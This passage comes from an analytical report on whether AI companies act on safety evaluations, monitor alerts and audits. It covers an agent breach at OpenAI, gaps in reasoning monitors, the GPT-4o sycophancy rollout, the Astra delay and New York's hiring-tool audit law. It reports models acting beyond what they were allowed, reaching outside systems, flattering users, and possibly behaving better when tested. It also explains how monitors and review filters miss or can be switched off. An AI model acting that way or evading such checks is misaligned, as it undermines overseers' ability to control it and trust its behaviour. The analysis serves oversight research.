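The best reply is that the leaders could have combined the signals. Suppose the odds of a serious problem start at 1 to 100, and each signal is five times as likely if there is a problem as if there is not. One signal raises the probability to about 5%, which may not justify stopping a test. Three independent signals raise it to about 56%. The real signals partly concerned the same message board, so they were not independent and the increase would be smaller. Still, someone who knew about the May sighting,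 the June alert and the July outage would have had much more reason to stop than someone who knew about only one.

The incident also shows a weakness in the test proposed earlier, which counts only warnings that the first reviewer judged serious. The June alert would not count, because the on-call staff decided that it did not require stopping, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how the May team judged what it saw. A company could therefore do well on this test while losing the kind of signal that OpenAI lost. The company should also plant several minor signals in different teams and see whether anyone connects them.

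Criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Deviant Machines*, which compares 11 families of theory with 18 AI incidents. They find that research on organisational deviance and industrial safety is among the closest matches. They draw on Barry Turner's idea of an "incubation period", in which warnings accumulate before a disaster without anyone recognising them. The 54 days from 26 May to 19 July fit that description.

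Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that these theories are plausible, because the incidents are limited to those that somebody noticed and disclosed. An incubation period can also be recognised only afterwards. OpenAI's staff presumably handled other alerts in those weeks that led to nothing, and to judge the June decision fairly we would need to know how many of them looked just as bad.

OpenAI's own accounts differ slightly on whether it should have responded sooner. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says "should have". With the second wording, OpenAI concedes a failure of judgement. The second document also says that weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and promises clearer rules on which teams must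 respond and who can stop or restart a test.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI had another kind of monitor that might have caught the agents much earlier, but it was not running on the evaluations involved in the incident. This monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it acts. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that they were probably not allowed to do it.

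OpenAI says its monitoring had historically focused on staff's use of coding agents rather than on research work. By the time of the incident, it covered most internal coding use and many of the training runs for the company's most advanced models. This partly supports the prediction about local norms, since the company most closely monitored the kind of work it was used to monitoring.

The support is only partial, because the prediction was about teams that have the same monitor and use it differently, and the researchers running ExploitGym had no reasoning monitor. The probability that a monitor produces a warning is roughly its coverage (the share of dangerous activity that it reads) multiplied by its detection rate. If both are 90%, the monitor will catch 81% of dangerous activity. In these evaluations coverage was zero, so the detection rate made no difference.

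A norm about how to run tests may also have been involved. Measuring a model's full ability is a good reason to turn off a filter that blocks its attempts, but testers could still run a monitor that only reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff, because it would not change the score. Either nobody had thought to extend monitoring to research work, or it needed too much computing power. OpenAI says it now uses significantly more computing power for this monitoring, so that may have been part of the reason.

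According to OpenAI, the monitoring system it had in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim warrants caution because OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so it already knew what the monitor had to find. Staff may also not act on a page. The June alert reached them two weeks before the breach, and they let the test continue.

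OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, was the second model involved in the breach. The requirement should close the gap in coverage, at least for these kinds of work.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate its Claude models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. A setting intended for internal use turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer. A company may have good reasons to let contractors see unfiltered answers, but they don't justify turning off logging.

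Anthropic's models also reached real outside systems during security tests, and it is unclear who was monitoring them. In a follow-up letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone there or at Irregular, a firm involved in the tests, had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July, a question Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed. It also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. If nobody was, even complete logs could not have served as a warning.

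### How many sessions people can review

Anthropic's monitoring pipeline sends about 50 trajectories a week to human reviewers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. A trajectory is the record of what an agent did during a task. A monitor flags suspicious ones, a second stage filters out false positives, and researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems read what remains. Roughly half of the text that Anthropic's agent software processes passes through the monitor at some point.

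OpenAI's figures are similar. Five months of monitoring its coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, or about 46 a week. This is a count of alerts, many of which staff had provoked on purpose, whereas Anthropic's figure is the number of items people review. But both companies have reduced an enormous amount of activity to a few dozen items.

Reviewing fifty cases a week at an hour each would take only a little more than one full-time reviewer. Hospital staff, by comparison, gave each pop-up five seconds. The reviewers are therefore unlikely to suffer from alarm fatigue, and they may read each case carefully. The risk is that the filter discards dangerous trajectories before anyone sees them.

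Reviewers cannot easily tell whether this is happening. Suppose that the monitor flags 5,000 trajectories a week, that 20 of them are dangerous, and that the filter passes on 50. A good filter might keep 16 of the dangerous ones, while a poor one might keep eight. With either filter the reviewers find real problems every week and may conclude that the system works. They could check by reading a random 50 of the 4,950 discarded trajectories, but they would expect to find only about 0.04 dangerous ones with the good filter and 0.12 with the poor one. They would usually find none and learn almost nothing. (Again, the numbers are invented.)

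Planting known cases works much better. If staff provoke 20 alerts on purpose and the filter discards 12 of them, the company learns at once that something is wrong. OpenAI's deliberate alerts make its totals harder to interpret, but they are probably more useful than the totals. This method also has a limit, because staff can only imitate dangers they have thought of, and few people would have thought of a message board run by hundreds of agents.

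Neither company's weekly figure measures how often a review led anyone to stop an agent or change a decision. Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict this omission if the monitoring were decoupled.

### Complaints about monitors

The incident gives no support to the remaining prediction, that objections would weaken oversight aids. Neither OpenAI's two accounts of the incident nor Axios and Fortune's reporting in August mentions a monitor that the company weakened because staff had complained.

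It is not much evidence against the prediction, though. Pennsylvania's commission had to publish each draft of its tool and hear objections in public, so anyone can trace what the commission removed. An AI company can raise a monitor's threshold by editing a settings file, and outsiders won't know unless the company discloses the change.

In both known cases, developers weakened safeguards because they got in the way of the work. OpenAI turned off safeguards to measure what its models could do, and Anthropic's contractor setting was meant for internal use. Interference with work may be a more common reason to weaken an oversight aid than organised opposition.

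There are simple ways to disable Anthropic's monitoring system, according to ai.rud.is, although Anthropic withholds the details from the public version of its report. If employees can use them, a team that finds the monitor annoying could switch it off without having to complain or persuade anyone. The team would then be acting like the Pennsylvania judges, who quietly disregarded the label, rather than the activists, who campaigned against the score.

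OpenAI strengthened its monitors after the breach. They now page researchers and security engineers, at any hour for the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects staff to pause an experiment if they cannot quickly rule out a real problem. Complaints are much more likely than under the old system, because false alarms now wake people and interrupt their research. If the prediction is right, pressure to weaken the monitors will show once the incident is less fresh and false alarms have accumulated, so the months after a scare are a poor time to look for weakened monitors.

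### Pressure to release

The main rival explanation is that OpenAI put speed first. Good evidence supports this, because the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring during tests were describing a problem very close to the gap that let the agents work unobserved. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article about them, adds that the company introduced no further security measures in response. It also reports that independent researchers found other security flaws at OpenAI, and that the company initially disregarded their reports. OpenAI maintains that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), another copy of the article.

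If pressure was the main cause, we would expect staff to have heeded the warnings that were easy to act on and neglected those that called for more disruptive action. This is roughly what happened before the breach. OpenAI repaired the service in July, which took about two days. It did not take the more disruptive steps of stopping the test in June or keeping evaluations closed in July until someone understood the agents' behaviour.

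But we would expect the same choices from people who did not realise how serious the problem was. Once OpenAI connected its models to the breach, it blocked ExploitGym entirely, shut down the family of models involved, stopped training the main one and put its largest planned training run on hold. This shows that the company would accept major losses to act on a warning when the danger was clear. It is weaker evidence about what leaders would have done in early July, because by late July the breach was public and inaction would have harmed the company too.

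Another complication is that OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the breach, so no release date depended directly on finishing its tests. A deadline may still have mattered, because GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same round of evaluations, and a company that hurries its product tests is likely to hurry its research tests too.

Pressure and poor information probably explain different parts of the incident. Pressure better explains why there was little monitoring, because executives heard the complaint and gave speed as their reason for going ahead. It is a much weaker explanation for why the leaders who handled the July outage had not heard about a message board their own responders had found. To blame pressure for the June decision as well, we would need evidence that the on-call staff were considering the schedule, such as a message about the delay that stopping would cause.

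In October 2026, three former OpenAI employees said that the company had used pretexts to fire them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information (WNYC, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) says that they were involved in investigating the Hugging Face breach. The firings came too late to explain the events of June. But if colleagues believe the former employees, they may be less willing to report awkward findings, even if OpenAI's account is true.

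### The account OpenAI banned before a shooting

Developers also monitor their customers, and one of OpenAI's alerts about a customer led to much fuller discussion than the June alert seems to have. In June 2025, the company flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence and banned it. In February 2026, its user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI staff had debated whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI said afterwards that the account had not met its threshold for contacting police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

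The early steps from danger to decision worked in this case. The monitor produced a warning, and the people who received it took it seriously and banned the account. But they did not pass the warning to anyone outside the company who could have investigated the user. As in June 2026, staff had a mild response and a drastic one available, and the company chose the mild one.

The drastic response here would have been to report a customer to the police. A mistaken report harms a customer who may have been writing fiction or venting, rather than delaying the company's work as stopping a test does. Commercial pressure is therefore a less natural explanation in this case.

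The number of flagged accounts also makes it hard to report them all. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, for policy breaches of all kinds. If only one ban in 10,000 involved possible violence, staff would have to decide whether to report an account about six times a day. Anthropic also reversed the ban in 42,000 of 398,000 appeals, or about 11%, so a ban does not prove that a user did something wrong.

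A threshold for reporting should depend on the costs of both mistakes. If a needless report does harm *c* and a missed attack does harm *h*, reporting is better on average whenever the probability of an attack is above

c / (c + h)

If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless report, the company should report any user with at least a 0.1% chance of carrying out an attack. Requiring the risk to be imminent is much stricter, and would exclude many people who plan an attack months ahead. The ratio is only an assumption. The police can also handle only a limited number of reports, and a needless one does more harm if it takes officers away from a better lead.

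OpenAI is writing severity thresholds for misbehaving models so that on-call staff will not have to decide from scratch when to escalate. These thresholds would probably have helped in June 2026. But staff already had a threshold when they discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, and the company's reason for not calling the police was that the account fell below it.

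## Safety evaluation results in release decisions

Staff who receive an alert about a running agent may have to act within minutes. Deciding whether to release a model takes days or weeks, and the people who decide can read a summary, take expert advice and follow rules they agreed in advance. A warning should therefore be more likely to change a release decision than to stop a running test.

### From the test to the decision

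OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company handles models that might kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Before a release, staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that OpenAI treats as a sign of danger. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The committee judges whether the model has crossed a danger threshold, or asks for a closer study.

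A model above the "High" threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. Above the "Critical" threshold, where a model could create a new kind of danger, OpenAI needs safeguards during development too. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report. The committee can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release. The chief executive or their delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

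On paper, a bad result will reach someone who can stop the release, but the committee has little power to make that person act on it. OpenAI's leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can decide without it. The committee must also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. If leaders accepted every recommendation, the committee might be influential, or it might only recommend what it expects them to accept. The number of rejected recommendations would still be useful, and OpenAI could count them because it has promised to document the committee's decisions and reasoning.

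### How sixteen answers became one sentence

Decision makers mostly see a summary of the results, so it matters a lot who writes it. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which its staff argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines the February 2026 report, which concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

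Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely", which meant a probability below 50%. Anthropic then messaged the other five to clarify their answers. Four changed to "Unlikely", and one never directly answered the question. According to the report, none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR saw only summaries of the conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds. However, Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Staff were also told at the start of the survey that it would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "we don't expect to see". Someone who put the probability at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 1%. An executive who read only the final sentence would know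 none of this, much as NASA's top managers did not see the contradictory data on the O-rings.

METR found the evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, largely because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating dangerous research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the survey. It had expected revisions to another Anthropic report on the same model in March, after finding several of the report's supporting claims weak.

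These corrections show that Anthropic did not ignore its reviewers, but they are modest evidence that evaluations affect releases. METR kept its main objections to the survey in its updated review. The model was already on sale by then, so the review could improve Anthropic's next report but could not affect the release decision.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it much too eager to please. It endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company explained the mistake in more detail in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ("Sycophancy" is the usual term for a model's tendency to flatter and agree.)

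Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. Experts also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some were concerned about its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

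OpenAI considered holding the update back because the testers were uneasy about it, but launched it because users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

OpenAI considered the testers' comments and decided against them, so it overrode their advice rather than failing to use it. The decision was also close to over-reliance on the numbers. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and A/B tests more weight than the vibe checks. OpenAI trusted its tools over its experts' judgement, which is the reverse of how Pennsylvania's judges had treated the sentencing tool.

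People tend to like flattery, so good A/B results should not have reassured anyone about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that users approve of 90% of flattering updates and 60% of others, and that one update in ten is flattering. A good A/B result then raises the probability that an update is flattering from 10% to about 14%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of flattering updates and 20% of others, and judge independently of the users, their unease raises it further, to about 33%. OpenAI treated the A/B results as a reason to discount the testers' unease, although both were evidence of flattery.

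The training made this worse because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward signals. OpenAI was training the model partly to win approval, then using approval to check the result.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would formally treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before releases, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early.

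### Was it a norm or commercial pressure?

One explanation is a norm at OpenAI of counting numbers, but not impressions, as evidence. OpenAI's release process supports this explanation. Some safety evaluations could already block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. The company used its results on hallucination and deception more to track progress, and it had not made behaviour problems formal grounds for a delay. These arrangements existed before the update, so the explanation is not circular. But it relies on OpenAI's own account, and a company may find it less embarrassing to admit trusting the wrong measurements than to admit rushing.

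Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was in a hurry. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from around that time that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". But this was a routine update, one of several major ones in a year, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a short delay would have done it much harm.

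The two explanations are hard to separate here because OpenAI went with numbers that measured what customers liked, and a norm that favours such numbers may come from commercial pressure. A better test would be a decision about a commercially valuable model with bad safety results. OpenAI would probably delay the model if it bases decisions on numbers, but find a reason to release it if commercial pressure matters more.

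### The Astra delay

OpenAI faced roughly this choice in August 2026. After several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule out that an upcoming model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to everything the model did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

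OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. It released the model within days, at first restricting the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

This is the best documented case of an evaluation result changing a developer's plans. OpenAI acted quickly, before it was sure of the result, and its response required extra computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

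The result was one reason for caution, and the Hugging Face breach a few weeks earlier was another. OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because of the breach. A company under investigation might have delayed a dangerous cyber model on weaker evidence than usual. The delay was also short, with less than four weeks between the first announcement and the release.

OpenAI also had considerable freedom in how to respond. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reached the Critical threshold, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote stricter rules, continued the work that met them and paused the rest. This may satisfy the framework, but OpenAI was deciding what counted as adequate while waiting to release the model.

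The available numbers are not enough to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made five would succeed at least once about 36% of the time with Astra and 93% of the time with Sol. Whether this large improvement is enough depends on the other defences, including software that blocks harmful requests and monitors that watch accounts for misuse.

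OpenAI also released Astra despite a bad test result. Patience (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, notes that the model's system card documents a real decline in how easily people can monitor its reasoning for signs of misalignment. The decline may have influenced how OpenAI monitored the model. But the 2025 framework has no threshold for how readable a model's reasoning must be, so it requires no response when readability gets worse.

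The difference between the two Astra results suggests that OpenAI gives the most weight to results it has tied to an action in advance. Cyber ability had a threshold and a required response, whereas sycophancy in 2025 and readable reasoning in 2026 did not. Virginia's sentencing tool probably influenced judges for a similar reason, since its recommendation changed what they had to justify in writing. A developer that wants its evaluations to affect release decisions could therefore do more by deciding beforehand how it will respond to a bad score than by adding tests.

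### When the company changes the rule

A company can still weaken a rule that ties a result to an action by rewriting it. Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. According to Axios, it withdrew the commitment in February 2026 in an update to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, this could lead to "a world that is less safe".

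The argument depends on what the other developers would do. If they would continue regardless, a pause gives them the lead and gains little time. But if a pause would persuade some of them to pause too, or lead governments to act, it could be very valuable. The case against Anthropic's change is that a promise to pause is mainly useful when a company has strong reasons not to pause. The strongest is that competitors may get ahead, so a company that drops the promise for that reason gives it up when it is most useful.

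Anthropic's stated reason for the change is about competitors rather than new safety information, so the change looks like deviance under the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed for revised safety policies. However, the test is harsh, because the change would count as deviance even if Anthropic's argument were correct.

The change partly fits the prediction that contested aids survive but lose detail or force. Anthropic's policy survived and lost force, but the company did not reduce the detail. Its August 2026 Risk Report runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. The cause also differed from that in Pennsylvania, where the commission weakened its tool to satisfy outsiders who would never have to use it. Anthropic weakened a rule that bound the company itself, and gave a reason other than outside objections.

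OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, also allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions keep the rule partly binding, and outsiders can at least check whether OpenAI has announced a change.

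Companies also tighten their rules. After the Hugging Face breach and the Astra tests, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and said it would extend its framework. The prediction from Pennsylvania is therefore incomplete, because a company may strengthen its oversight aids just after an accident.

Customers may be the next to put pressure on Astra's safeguards. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and it plans to adjust them to do so less often. Customers' complaints will have weakened the safeguards only if the adjustments also prevent some justified interruptions.

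The withdrawal is best understood as a changed rule rather than non-use. Non-use would mean that a result required a pause under the existing rule and the company carried on without considering it. Abandoning the rule before any such result arrives may be a mistake, but it does not involve ignoring a result. No published result shows that Anthropic had reached the point of having to pause in February 2026, and METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low.

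The distinction no longer holds if a company moves a threshold because a model is about to cross it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid a warning, but to rule that out, an outsider would need to know when the company chose the new wording and what test results it had at the time.

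### Models that stay inside the company

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than those they had released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that the companies were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

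If this is right, bad safety results are keeping valuable products off the market, the opposite of what the Pennsylvania case would suggest. But Mills's sources were anonymous, and a company may delay a model for other reasons, such as the cost of running it. Some of the sources also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, so they did not expect the caution to last.

Withholding a model also does less for safety than it seems to. OpenAI never intended to release the main model behind the Hugging Face breach. A company could act on every bad evaluation result in its release decisions and still let its own staff use the same models. Anthropic told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

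Researchers therefore need to look at decisions about training and internal use, as well as releases, to find out whether evaluations matter. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers significant agents that only staff use if they are substantially more capable than earlier systems. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment. It is harder for outsiders to see what these reviews lead to, because there is no public announcement when staff start using a model.

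Leaders may also have good reasons to trust evaluations less than they used to. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people could trick their testers. In March, METR had already warned that Opus 4.6 might behave better when it recognised a test, and had noted minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment missed. A reassuring result from such a test deserves less weight, so a leader who discounts it may be using the evaluation properly. The same reasoning doesn't justify discounting a bad result, because a model that hides its faults would be unlikely to fake one.

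### What outside reviewers can see

METR's reviews are the most detailed outside evidence on how Anthropic handles its results, but they mainly examine whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions and contain much less about whether it changed a decision. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

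They thought Anthropic was probably right to consider the risk low, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were much less confident in the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

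METR had much more access for a November study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

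To tell whether anyone used the test results, a reviewer would need the committee's advice, the leaders' decision and some idea of what they would have decided otherwise, as well as the full results. To record the last of these, companies could have leaders write down, before they see the results, whether they expect to release a model and under what conditions. The reviewer could then count how often bad results changed the plan. The outside assessors who now work inside OpenAI are well placed to try this, since their arrangements with the company include discussions with employees.

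OpenAI's framework already suggests a similar check for monitors. Its examples of evidence that human oversight works include studies showing that people "reliably understand and act on monitor flags before significant harm occurred". This only illustrates what OpenAI might do, but such studies would measure how people respond to flags, which better detection cannot fix. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), whose research agenda had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also conclude that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and argue that developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them. This is expert opinion rather than a measurement of how developers behave, but it attributes much of the problem to how safety methods are used rather than to their quality.

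## Organisations that deploy AI systems

Many hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI built by an outside company. They may receive an audit or a system card about a model they cannot inspect, and their staff have to decide whether the model is good enough for their own patients, job applicants or clients.

Organisations that deploy AI systems often have no test result to consider, because nobody has tested the system where they use it. Pennsylvania's judges had the label on a form in front of them, so the comparison applies only when people had a result and ignored it. If nobody ran a test, the organisation needs money, staff or a legal duty to run one.

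### What New York City requires

New York City made testing a legal duty with Local Law 144, which the council passed in 2021 and took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

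The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example in which a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.979. Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination.

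Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the department's examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women a ratio of 0.33. An employer could post that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might break other discrimination laws.

### How the definition of a covered tool changed

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's definition, a tool does this if the employer relies only on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors.

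Employers can easily stay outside this definition. If a company gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a hiring decision and the interview and CV 30% each, the law covers the tool. If the company weights all three equally, the score no longer outweighs the others and the tool is probably exempt, although the score may still determine who gets the job. A company that sets no explicit weights can say that the score matters less than the interview, and outsiders cannot check.

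For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who work with the law, many of them auditors. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted described lobbying by AI vendors and large employers. Groves and colleagues conclude that this lobbying narrowed the law's definition of covered tools until most companies considered theirs exempt.

The department's published drafts show much less narrowing than this suggests. All three conditions were already in the first draft, the September *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), which covered tools that employers used to "overrule or modify" a human conclusion. After the first round of comments, the department issued a second *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) in December, which dropped "or modify" to ensure the definition was "focused".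 The rule then probably no longer covered a recruiter who moved an applicant from third place to fifth because of a score, unless the score outweighed everything else.

In response to the next round of comments, the final rule instead widened the definition of machine learning by dropping a condition about how developers refine their models.

If lobbying caused the main narrowing, it must therefore have worked before the first draft, and the published drafts cannot show whether it did. The department may also have chosen the three conditions without any pressure. In the last round of comments, civil society groups often asked the department to remove the "substantially assist" test, while industry asked to keep it. The department could not delete words from the law, but it could have defined them more broadly.

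The final rule did not give employers everything they asked for. It kept the requirement to give applicants ten working days' notice before using a tool. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, had objected to this requirement, as the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* records. The hospital system had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year and said the delay would prolong staff shortages.

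### The changes compared with Pennsylvania's

| | Pennsylvania | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| What the law demanded | A risk assessment tool | A yearly bias audit of some hiring tools |
| Who pressed for less | Activists and defence lawyers | Employers and software vendors |
| What they feared | Biased or harsher sentences | A broad and burdensome law |
| What shrank | The information on each form | The range of tools covered |
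| What happened to the detail | The commission removed most of it | The department added some |
| Who decides whether the aid applies | Nobody, because software applies it | The employer |
| Duty to act on a bad result | None | None, beyond publishing it |

New York's audit requirements became more detailed over successive drafts. The final rule requires employers to publish the number of applicants in each group and the number of people the tool assessed whose sex or race was unknown. The department also tightened the definition of an independent auditor, who may not have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

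The final rule allows auditors to omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the department's first example, the only ratio below 0.8 is the 0.789 for Native American women, which an auditor could omit because they are only 17 of the 2,571 applicants. There is a good statistical reason to allow this, since the ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of them. The employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio. The change removes false alarms more than it removes information, but it makes discrimination against small groups harder to see.

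The biggest difference from Pennsylvania is that the activists who asked for less there would never have had to use the risk score, while the employers who asked for less in New York would have to pay for the audits. Employers are also best placed to act on an audit, by changing a biased tool or dropping it, so more detail might make them less willing to have one.

### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits and notices of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

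Even these low rates may be too high for employers in general, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers they already knew had posted audits. On the other hand, the students could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants, and follow-up emails turned up two more audits.

The study's title refers to the difficulty of interpreting missing audits. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may have paid for an audit and hidden it. Outsiders cannot tell which of these is true, so they cannot say how many employers are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

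Some employers do seem to have hidden their results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and declined to post it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits did. Suppose half of all audits contain a ratio below 0.8, and employers publish 90% of the clean audits but only 5% of the others. About 95% of the published audits would then be clean. (These rates are invented.)

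Hiding a bad audit may cost an employer less than publishing it. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. A federal discrimination case can cost far more, and the published audit could serve as evidence in it. Unlike a judge who passes over a label, an employer that hides an audit for this reason has read it, understood it and acted on it, though only to protect itself.

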